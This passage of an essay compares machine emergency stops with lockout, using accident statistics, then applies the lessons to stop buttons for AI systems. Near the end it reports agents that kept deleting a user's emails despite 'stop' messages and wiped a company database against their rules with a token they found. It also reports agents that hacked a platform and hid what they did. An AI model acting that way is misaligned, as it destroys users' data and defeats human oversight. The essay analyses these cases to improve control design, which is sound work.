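Many machinery accidents happen during these tasks. In the Dutch database, 36% of accidents happened during unblocking, cleaning or maintenance. Of the 457 French automation accidents, 31% happened during cleaning, repairs, adjustment, testing and similar work, according to the figures in *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts*. The injuries may also be worse. *Comparative analysis of machine accidents in the maintenance and production phase*, a project summary from Quebec's workplace safety research institute (IRSST), refers to several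 studies in which maintenance accidents had much more serious consequences than production accidents.

### Why the stop usually comes too late

Maintenance makes almost every part of the time inequality worse. Guards are often open or off because the worker has to reach the parts behind them. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* reports that workers at small Australian manufacturers frequently removed guards because it was hard to do the job with them in place. A guard removed for a repair may also stay off afterwards. In a study of 100 accidents, RIVM found that unsafe situations had often existed long before anyone got hurt.

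When the guard is off, the worker may be only a few centimetres from the moving parts. A sudden start can then cause injury before even the prepared volunteers in the robot experiments could have pressed a button.

The stop is also likely to be out of reach for someone lying under a conveyor or leaning into a press with both arms, because designers usually put the control panel where the operator stands during production. A colleague at the panel can reach the button but may not be able to see the person in the machine.

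Finally, the worker does not expect the machine to move, as in most of the 177 Swedish accidents mentioned earlier, and is probably concentrating on a stuck part or a loose bolt.

### Why pressing the stop is not lockout

Instead of locking out a machine, a worker can press the emergency stop before reaching in, to keep the machine from starting. This takes a second and is safer than reaching into a running machine, but it leaves out most of what lockout does. The table compares the two, using the steps the US lockout standard requires.

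| Step in lockout | What happens if the worker only presses the emergency stop |
|---|---|
| Shut down the machine | The machine stops, or one section of it does |
| Disconnect it from its energy sources | The supply usually stays connected |
| Block or release stored energy | Air pressure, springs and raised parts may still move the machine |
| Lock the isolator and attach a warning tag | Anyone can release the button |
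| Check that the energy is really gone | The machine looks dead, but nobody has tested it |

Turning off a control switch leaves the power supply connected, so a short circuit or another person can start the machine, as New Mexico State University's *Introduction to Lockout/Tagout* explains. An electrician who opens a cabinet after pressing the emergency stop may also find live terminals inside.

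Stored energy is a particular problem when workers clear jams. The jammed object may be the only thing holding back a tensioned belt or a cylinder full of compressed air. When the worker pulls it out, the machine moves, even though the motor has no power. Lockout procedures require the worker to release the pressure or block the part before clearing the jam.

On a long production line, an emergency stop may cover only one section. For example, a worker might stop a conveyor and climb onto it to free a box at the far end, where a mechanical pusher moves boxes onto the next conveyor. If the pusher belongs to the next section, it still has power. As soon as the worker straightens the box, a sensor may detect it and trigger the pusher.

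The last difference is who controls the restart. A properly designed emergency stop holds the machine still until someone releases it, so a colleague can't restart the machine just by pressing the start button. But a colleague might find the emergency stop pressed, assume that whoever pressed it has left, release it and restart the machine. A padlock prevents this because the worker inside the machine has the key. When several people work on one machine, each can add a lock, and nobody can restart it until the last of them has come out.

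In the Quebec accident mentioned earlier, a colleague reset the emergency stop without realising that this would restart the machine. If the machine had been locked out, resetting the stop would not have restarted it.

A better-documented death involved another substitute for lockout. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) reproduces an OSHA summary of an accident in a ribbon blender, an industrial mixer with revolving blades. An employee was inside the mixer, cleaning it, when a supervisor switched it on from a remote control panel. The blades caught and killed the employee. The supervisor did not know that anyone was inside and could not have seen him from the panel. The supervisor had assumed that a small switch on the mixer was open, which would have kept it from starting. OSHA named the lack of a proper lockout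 procedure as a cause.

An emergency stop on the mixer might have saved this man if he had pressed it before climbing in, because the supervisor could not have started the mixer until someone released the button. But someone could still have released it, wrongly assuming it was safe to do so. A lock on the isolator would have protected him whatever the supervisor believed about the switch.

Interlocks cannot safely replace lockout either. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* describes four Swiss accidents in which the interlock switch on a guard failed. One accident killed a person cleaning a horizontal mixer, and another killed a person repairing a palletiser, a machine that stacks goods on pallets.

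People probably rely on a button or a switch because locking out a machine can take much longer than clearing a jam. In an invented example, if a jam takes 20 seconds to clear and lockout takes five minutes, a worker who clears ten jams in a shift would spend 50 minutes on lockout and just over three minutes clearing jams. Bulzacchelli and colleagues report several proposals for reducing the time spent on lockout, such as keeping locks close to the isolators, labelling the isolators clearly, and designing machines so that people can do routine jobs without removing the guards.

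### The American study of 592 fatal incidents

Bulzacchelli and colleagues wanted to know how energy came to be released in fatal maintenance accidents. They searched OSHA's investigation summaries for the keyword "lockout" and found 592 incidents in American manufacturing between 1984 and 1997, with 624 deaths. They read each summary and sorted the incidents as follows:

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
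|---|---|---|
| Definitely no attempt at lockout | 348 | 58.8% |
| Probably no attempt | 55 | 9.3% |
| Attempt failed because of human error | 31 | 5.2% |
| Mechanical failure despite energy control procedures | 7 | 1.2% |
| Unclear | 151 | 25.5% |

The first two rows add up to 68%, which later publications sometimes round to 70%. In the "probable" cases, someone started the machine by accident, or on purpose without knowing that the victim was close to it. The mixer death would have been one of these if the summary had not also mentioned the missing lockout procedure.

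Classifying the incidents took some judgement. A second person independently classified a tenth of them and agreed with the first on this question in 80% of cases. That is reasonable for short summaries written by many different investigators, but it means the percentages are approximate.

Repairs accounted for 18% of the fatal incidents, cleaning for 17%, installing or dismantling equipment for 13% and clearing jams for 11%. Only 3% happened while someone was simply operating the equipment. The most common combinations of task and machine were cleaning a mixer (26 incidents) and cleaning a conveyor (23).

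Machines caught or crushed 52% of the victims, and electric current killed another 26%. An emergency stop is almost useless against electrocution, because nobody can press it in time and pressing it in advance may leave the wires live.

Among the workers killed whose job was known, 31% were maintenance and repair workers and 30% were operators and other production workers. Under the American standard, many production workers need only learn what lockout is for, not how to carry it out. A machine operator who has to clear a jam may therefore have neither a lock nor the training to use one, and may have to rely on the buttons on the control panel. Bulzacchelli and colleagues recommend full lockout training for some production workers.

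The study does not show how many victims had relied on an emergency stop. Other figures suggest that many had not stopped the machine at all. In a US government survey of workers injured while servicing equipment, cited by New Mexico State University, 80% had not turned the equipment off beforehand. NIOSH investigated 152 deaths during installation, maintenance and repair between 1982 and 1997, and attributed 124 (82%) to a failure to fully cut off, block or release the energy. In another 11%, people had cut off the energy but not locked or tagged the isolator, and in 7% they had not checked that the energy was gone.

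NIOSH's 82% would include workers who pressed only the emergency stop as well as those who left the machine running. Nobody seems to have counted the two groups separately, so it is unclear how many deaths result from confusing an emergency stop with lockout.

### How strong the case for lockout is

Bulzacchelli and colleagues found few deaths after an attempt at lockout, and they infer that lockout prevents deaths when people use it properly. The small number alone does not show this, because there would also be few such deaths if workers rarely attempted lockout. Their data cover only fatal accidents, so they omit every job in which a worker locked out the machine and was unhurt, just as injury files omit successful emergency stops.

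What matters is how the deaths compare with the number of jobs:

**risk without lockout ÷ risk with lockout = (deaths without ÷ deaths with) × (jobs with ÷ jobs without)**

The study gives the first fraction on the right but not the second. If we count incidents instead of deaths, 403 happened without an attempt at lockout and 38 happened after an attempt or while energy controls were in use. The table shows how many times as dangerous a job without lockout would be, depending on how often workers try to lock out their machines. The last column assumes that workers had attempted lockout in all 151 unclear incidents, which is the assumption least favourable to lockout.

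| Share of jobs in which workers attempt lockout | Using only the clear incidents | If all unclear incidents followed an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 0.2 times |
| 25% | 3.5 times | 0.7 times |
| 50% | 11 times | 2.1 times |
| 75% | 32 times | 6.4 times |

If workers attempt lockout in at least half of all jobs, the data favour it even on the least favourable assumption. If they attempt it in only a tenth, the data show little benefit or none. High use can't be taken for granted, since the small American metalworking businesses described earlier met only 8% of the requirements for lockout procedures before they got help. (That figure measures procedures and not what workers actually did, and it comes from a later period.)

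The calculation also assumes that jobs with and without lockout are otherwise alike, which they probably aren't. Workers may be more willing to lock out a machine for a day-long repair than for a 20-second jam. The repair exposes them to the machine for much longer, so lockout would look less useful than it is. On the other hand, careful workers may both lock out their machines and take fewer other risks, which would make lockout look more useful than it is.

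The keyword search could also have skewed the results. If investigators used the word "lockout" mainly when someone had failed to lock out a machine, the search would have missed some deaths that followed an attempted lockout.

Workers had definitely not attempted lockout in 59.6% of the fatal incidents before the American lockout standard took effect in January 1990, and in 57.2% afterwards. Death rates provide no evidence that the standard helped beyond the general improvement in workplace safety. But some employers already used lockout before it became compulsory and others ignored the rule afterwards, so these comparisons are better evidence about the effect of the rule than about the effect of lockout itself.

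The better argument for lockout is that a machine with no energy supply and no stored energy cannot move, however slowly the worker reacts. "Properly used" lockout therefore always works against the energy it controls, and the main uncertainty is how often people use it properly. Of the 38 incidents that happened despite attempted lockout or other energy controls, 31 involved human error.

### French, British and Finnish reviews

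Three European reviews point to similar causes. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* summarises all of them. The most detailed is by Blaise and Welitz (2010), who examined 88 machinery accidents from the French EPICEA database that happened outside normal production between 1998 and 2007. They found organisational causes in 69% of the accidents, mainly failures to follow procedures such as lockout. Technical causes, such as missing guards or machines that were hard to maintain, played a part in 51%, and human causes, particularly workers who knew too little about the risks, in 15%. (An accident could have more than one cause.)

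Shaw (2010) reviewed 100 British accident investigations from 2002 to 2007. The main contributing causes were poor design, failure to lock out machines, disabled protection, and inadequate maintenance or fault reporting. Lind (2008) studied 33 reports of fatal and severe accidents in Finnish industrial maintenance and traced the accidents to work organisation, workplace conditions and unsafe acts. The summary of Lind's recommendations includes better planning and supervision, and preventing unintended start-ups, but does not mention emergency stops.

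Whether an analyst blames the organisation is partly a matter of judgement. If a worker skips lockout because the nearest lock is in another building, one analyst may record an unsafe act, while another may record a management failure.

The French review also shows the limits of lockout, because it lists the stage of work at which each accident happened:

| Stage of work | Share of the 88 accidents |
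|---|---|
| Preventive maintenance, such as cleaning, setting and inspection | 32% |
| Repairs and related troubleshooting | 30% |
| Diagnosing a fault | 15% |
| Adjusting and testing before the machine returns to production | 14% |
| Dealing with jams and other production problems | 8% |

Diagnosis and testing, which together account for 29%, often require the machine to be powered. A technician can't find out why a motor runs unevenly while the motor is locked off. Bulzacchelli and colleagues also distinguish troubleshooting, which may need live equipment, from the repair that follows, which might not. They classified 10% of the American incidents as troubleshooting, testing or inspection.

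An emergency stop is more useful for this live work than for other maintenance because the technician knows that the machine may move, can often run it slowly, and can carry a stop or ask a colleague to stand by with one. Technicians still need a speed limit, like the one for programming robots, to give them time to use the stop. They should lock out the machine after finding the fault and before fixing it, but this step is easy to skip, particularly when a repair takes several rounds of testing and adjustment.

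### Robots

Many robot accidents also happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, according to OSHA, when a worker may be within the robot's reach. A fence usually keeps people away from a large industrial robot during normal production, so the remaining accidents tend to happen when someone has a reason to go inside the fence.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) has the best recent figures on deaths. Layne searched a national register of work deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the descriptions. He found 41 deaths involving robots, and in 32 of them the robot struck or otherwise touched the victim while moving under its own power.

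At least 24 of the 41 deaths (59%) happened during robot maintenance. The descriptions included the type of maintenance for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of those 17 the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne does not count programming separately.

The true share for maintenance is probably higher, because some descriptions were too short to include what the victim was doing. Maintenance appears in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of those from 2005 on. The later descriptions were more detailed, with the share that named the type of robot rising from 53% to 91% over the same period, so the increase does not show that maintenance became more dangerous. Official codes are even less complete than the descriptions. The code for people caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning covers only 11 of the 41 deaths.

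Layne also describes several accidents that investigators had looked into:

- A worker was on top of a robot, looking for maintenance tools, when the moulding machine it served started a new cycle automatically.
- Something unintentionally triggered a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck a worker.
- A worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started again and crushed him.

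None of these robots had been properly powered down and locked out. In each case the victim had little or no warning, so even an emergency stop within reach would probably not have prevented contact.

A colleague's help can also come very late. In the first American robot death, which Layne dates to 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant and kept running, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. An earlier report had called a 1984 death the first publicly documented case.

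Layne's study shows that many robot deaths happen during work for which lockout is the normal protection. It gives no figures for emergency stops, so it doesn't show how often someone had pressed one or could have.

Studies of injuries provide less information about maintenance. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 severe robot accidents in reports to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, mostly causing finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso, and mobile robots in the other 23, mostly causing fractures to the legs and feet. The abstract does not break the accidents down by task or mention emergency stops. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and more detailed accident reports.

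*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest collection, with 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. It records whether the robot had power, but not whether the worker was maintaining it. The robot was powered in 49% of the claims and unpowered in 19%, and the rest were unclear.

Many of the Ohio injuries did not involve a moving robot. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting parts, accounted for 21% of the claims, and falls, slips and trips for 11%. In about 41%, an object or machine struck or caught the worker. That is a rough upper limit on the share that stopping a robot could have affected, since something other than the robot caused some of these injuries.

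The Netherlands does not appear to have published a count of robot accidents by task. *A scientific approach to get a GRIP on practical robot safety* (Steijn, van Oosterhout and van Gulijk) proposes using the Dutch accident database to study robots, but illustrates the idea with an invented accident. In it, warehouse staff tape over a driverless vehicle's collision sensor because it keeps stopping the vehicle, and the vehicle later runs into an employee.

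Answering this question better would require more detailed injury records. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* notes that injury databases have no standard code for robots and lack details of how the accidents happened. In Ohio, each claim describes the accident in only one to three sentences, which leaves little room to mention an emergency stop that nobody pressed.

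In one of the Ohio claims, an employee working on a driverless vehicle reached underneath it for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand. The description does not make clear whether the switch was an emergency stop.

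## What this implies for stops that people trigger on AI systems

Lawmakers and technology companies now want people to be able to stop AI systems in an emergency too. The European Union has written a stop button into law, and Microsoft and its chief executive have each proposed rules.

### What the law and Microsoft ask for

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, covers only AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Their overseers must be able to interrupt them through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to detect anomalies and override or reverse the system's output.

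Companies do not have to comply yet. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

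Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, would require the company's own models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft plans to train models on the code after public feedback. The rule covers whether a model obeys a stop but doesn't address whether anyone can trigger one in time.

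The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, addressed the second problem in October. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports his call for an "emergency brake" that would let an "authorized person" halt a model at any moment, even partway through a task. Nadella also wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, because any capable system can make mistakes and an attacker can compromise it. A stop that relies on the model to carry it out could therefore fail in an emergency.

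Article 14 sets no limit on how long a stop may take, whereas the American rule for rubber mills limits how far the rollers may travel after someone triggers the stop. A company could therefore provide a button that works as designed but stops the system too late to prevent harm.

### An email agent that its owner could not reach

As with a machine, the response time plus the run-down time must be shorter than the time to harm. For software, run-down time includes the time other computers take to finish commands the system has already sent.

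In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, connected her inbox to an agent called OpenClaw, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, in this case by running commands on her Mac mini computer. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation, and her instruction got lost.

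At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, then told it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. It kept running commands to delete her emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

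By 6:01 Yue had noticed the danger and decided to act, but she had no stop within reach. Her messages went to the same software that had just lost her earlier instruction, much as the tube-bending machine's two-hand protection depended on the controller with the programming error. A button on her phone that shut down the program directly would probably have ended the deletions about two minutes sooner. Because the agent was working through the inbox in batches, even her late stop may have saved some emails.

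### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been doing a routine task and tried to fix a problem with login credentials. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds and the agent did not ask for confirmation. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing about it.

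Nine seconds is 12 times the 0.75 seconds that an average person needs to respond to a danger they recognise. But someone watching a coding agent has to read its commands and work out that one of them will destroy live data, which can take much longer.

The time available to stop the agent was probably much shorter than nine seconds anyway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a single deletion command. Railway's system carried it out immediately. Stopping the agent after it sent the command would not have prevented the deletion, so the accident resembles one on a press that does its damage in a single stroke.

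The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records. Railway later recovered the data.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's trading accident shows how long people can take to stop a system even when it does harm continuously, although the system was conventional software and not AI. On 1 August 2012, the American firm's system malfunctioned while processing 212 customer orders. Over 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders to the stock market and made more than 4 million trades, according to the order against the firm by the SEC, the US markets regulator. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the losses exceeded $460 million and brought Knight close to bankruptcy.

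Forty-five minutes is 3,600 times as long as the 0.75-second response, so reaching a button can have taken only a small part of that time. There were warning signs, but they did not lead anyone to stop the system. According to the SEC (2013), staff had not acted on 97 automated emails from Knight's own systems.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Five minutes would be a very slow response in a factory, but if the loss grew evenly, a stop at that point would have avoided almost 90% of it, or over $400 million.

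A needless halt also loses a trading firm business, which can make staff reluctant to press the stop. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that trading firms should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Such a control would be a protective stop, so it would not depend on staff reading emails such as the 97 that Knight's system sent.

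News reports, like injury files, leave out most successful stops, so these three incidents can't show how often stops work on software. Article 14 would probably not have covered any of the three systems, because email assistants, coding agents and trading software are generally not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### What carries over from machines

Problems may be even harder to notice with software than with machinery. People use an agent so that they can do something else, and other tasks slowed people's responses in the robot experiments. An agent also gives no physical warning, such as a tug on the sleeve. Unless the software raises an alarm, its user may find out only by reading a log or noticing that a file is missing.

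Nadella's phrase "authorized person" leaves open who may press the stop. Factory stops are usually meant for anyone nearby to use. The same arrangement helped on the fishing boat Norisle, where someone other than the person at the controls stopped the winch. If only two people at a company can stop an AI system and it malfunctions while both are asleep, the reach time includes the time it takes to wake one of them.

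One reason to restrict access to the stop is that an attacker could use an open one to shut down, for example, a hospital's scheduling system. But companies could let many employees pause a system and only a few restart it. That would match the practice on machines, where pressing the stop is easy and releasing it is a separate, deliberate step.

The AI Act's "safe state" also has a counterpart in machinery. A walking humanoid robot can fall if someone cuts its power, and software can do harm by stopping halfway. For example, if someone stops an agent after it has withdrawn money from one account but before it has deposited the money in another, the money is missing from both. Employees who know this can happen may hesitate to press the stop button, so designers need to decide in advance how the system will finish or cancel work in progress.

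An AI stop also needs testing, because otherwise a company might not discover that its button no longer works until an emergency. Software can change every week, so a year-old test may show little about the current system.

### Undoing the harm

Engineers can often reverse the damage when software goes wrong, for example by restoring a deleted file, whereas an injury such as a severed finger may be permanent. For software, it therefore helps to distinguish the time until damage occurs from the time until nobody can repair it.

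After the PocketOS accident, Railway changed its system so that data deleted by a software command stays recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case for data deleted through its website. This lengthened the time to harm from nine seconds to 48 hours, which did far more than any faster stop button could have because it gives people time to notice a deletion, discuss it and reverse it.

The delay protects only data on Railway, and only if someone notices in time, so Abdelwahab's claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. Recovery also does not undo everything, since PocketOS's customers still went more than a day without their bookings. Some actions can't be undone at all. Nobody can make strangers forget confidential files that an agent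 has published, and a firm that has bought shares at a bad price usually has to sell them at a loss.

### Stopping many copies

A factory has a fixed number of machines, but one AI model can run as hundreds of agents at once. BNN Bloomberg reports that Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman told Reuters that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done.

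If someone needed ten seconds to stop each of 700 agents by hand, the last would run for almost two hours. Separate automatic stops would be faster but might not be reliable enough. If each stop worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, the chance of stopping all 700 would be only about 50%:

**0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50**

A single control that cuts off every agent's access would avoid this problem. But some emergency stops on machines miss a dangerous part, and this control could likewise miss some agents if the company has lost track of where they are running. People also take longer to think of using a stop when agents hide what they have done.

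### Pausing before risky actions

Software can also wait for a person's approval before each risky step, which few machines can do during normal production. The time inequality then no longer applies, because a slow or absent supervisor delays the step instead of allowing an accident.

In the 2026 incidents, Yue had told her agent not to act without her approval, and the coding agent had rules against destructive commands without the user's explicit consent. These were only instructions to the model. The first agent lost its instruction, and the second did not follow its rules. An approval step is more reliable when separate software blocks the action until a person confirms it, which Nadella's separation of model and controls would allow. For example, Railway's own agent prepares destructive changes for a user to review before they take effect.

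Frequent approval requests can also lead supervisors to approve them without reading. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes 33 minutes a day. If 999 out of 1,000 requests are harmless, a supervisor who approves everything unread will almost always be right. Workers skip lockout for similar reasons when a jam takes 20 seconds to clear. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system, but asking for approval only before the few actions that could do serious damage would probably help more.

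Some actions should be impossible for an agent. The PocketOS agent's token gave it access to everything in the user's Railway account, although a narrower token would have been enough for the work. Limiting what an agent can access is the closest equivalent to a machine guard, because it protects the data even when nobody is available to trigger a stop.

### Whether a stop requirement is worth having

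One argument for requiring a stop is that designers and owners often leave it out otherwise. The shirt press in Massachusetts had no proper emergency stop, and few boat owners have bought the winch stop, partly because of its cost. A legal requirement makes designers think about stopping before they sell the product, when changes are usually cheaper.

To show that it can halt an AI system safely, a company has to find out where the system is running, what it can access and what happens to unfinished work. This knowledge is useful even if nobody ever presses the stop.

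Critics worry that the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight will create false confidence. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a speaker named Walter, who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once someone is watching. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on oversight when "there is no evidence that it actually works".

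The second objection is overstated for emergency stops on machines. Nobody has measured how often these stops prevent injuries, but they probably limited injuries in 5 of the 100 Dutch accidents. The worry about false confidence has some support. People in Nagamachi's experiment stood closer to a robot when it moved slowly, and a worker who presses the emergency stop instead of locking out a machine may feel safer than they are. However, no study appears to have tested whether people take more risks because a machine has an emergency stop.

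Which argument is stronger depends on how the harm happens:

| How the harm happens | Example | What a person can achieve by pressing the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually and visibly | Mistaken trades, emails deleted in batches | Avoid much of the harm, if the stop is within reach |
| In one step, but reversibly | A deleted database with a backup | Keep the agent from doing more damage during the recovery |
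| In one step and irreversibly | Publishing confidential files | Almost nothing |
| Gradually but out of sight | Agents that cover their tracks | Nothing until someone notices |

The machinery evidence supports requiring a stop, mainly because of the first kind of harm. A runaway trading system resembles the fishing winch, which is slow enough that a late press can still prevent some of the harm. A stop is also useful for the second kind because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to fix it.

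The critics are right that a stop button does little to prevent irreversible harm done in a single step. An AI system that can publish a company's files in under a second is more like a table saw, which can injure someone before anyone presses stop, so a button would mostly reassure people. To prevent this kind of harm, the company needs narrow permissions, approval steps outside the model and automatic stops. When harm builds up out of sight, the company first needs better monitoring.

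To prevent false confidence, EU machinery law accepts the emergency stop only as a back-up to other safeguards. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight should reduce risks "in particular" where they persist despite the Act's other requirements. This suggests a similar back-up role, but less clearly, so a company could still rely too heavily on a stop button. Lawmakers could easily borrow the machinery wording.

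Nobody knows what share of AI accidents belongs in each row of the table, and we can't estimate it from the Dutch finding that a stop would have made little difference in 67 of 100 machine accidents. But AI companies could collect better evidence than factories have. Nadella wants every meaningful action by a model to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. If the record also included every use of the stop, it would include the successful stops that are missing from injury files.

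A company could test what a stop prevented by loading a copy of the agent into a sealed-off environment and letting it continue from the moment someone pressed the stop. It could repeat the test several times, because an agent may not behave the same way twice. If the copy deleted the files in eight runs out of ten, the stop probably saved them.
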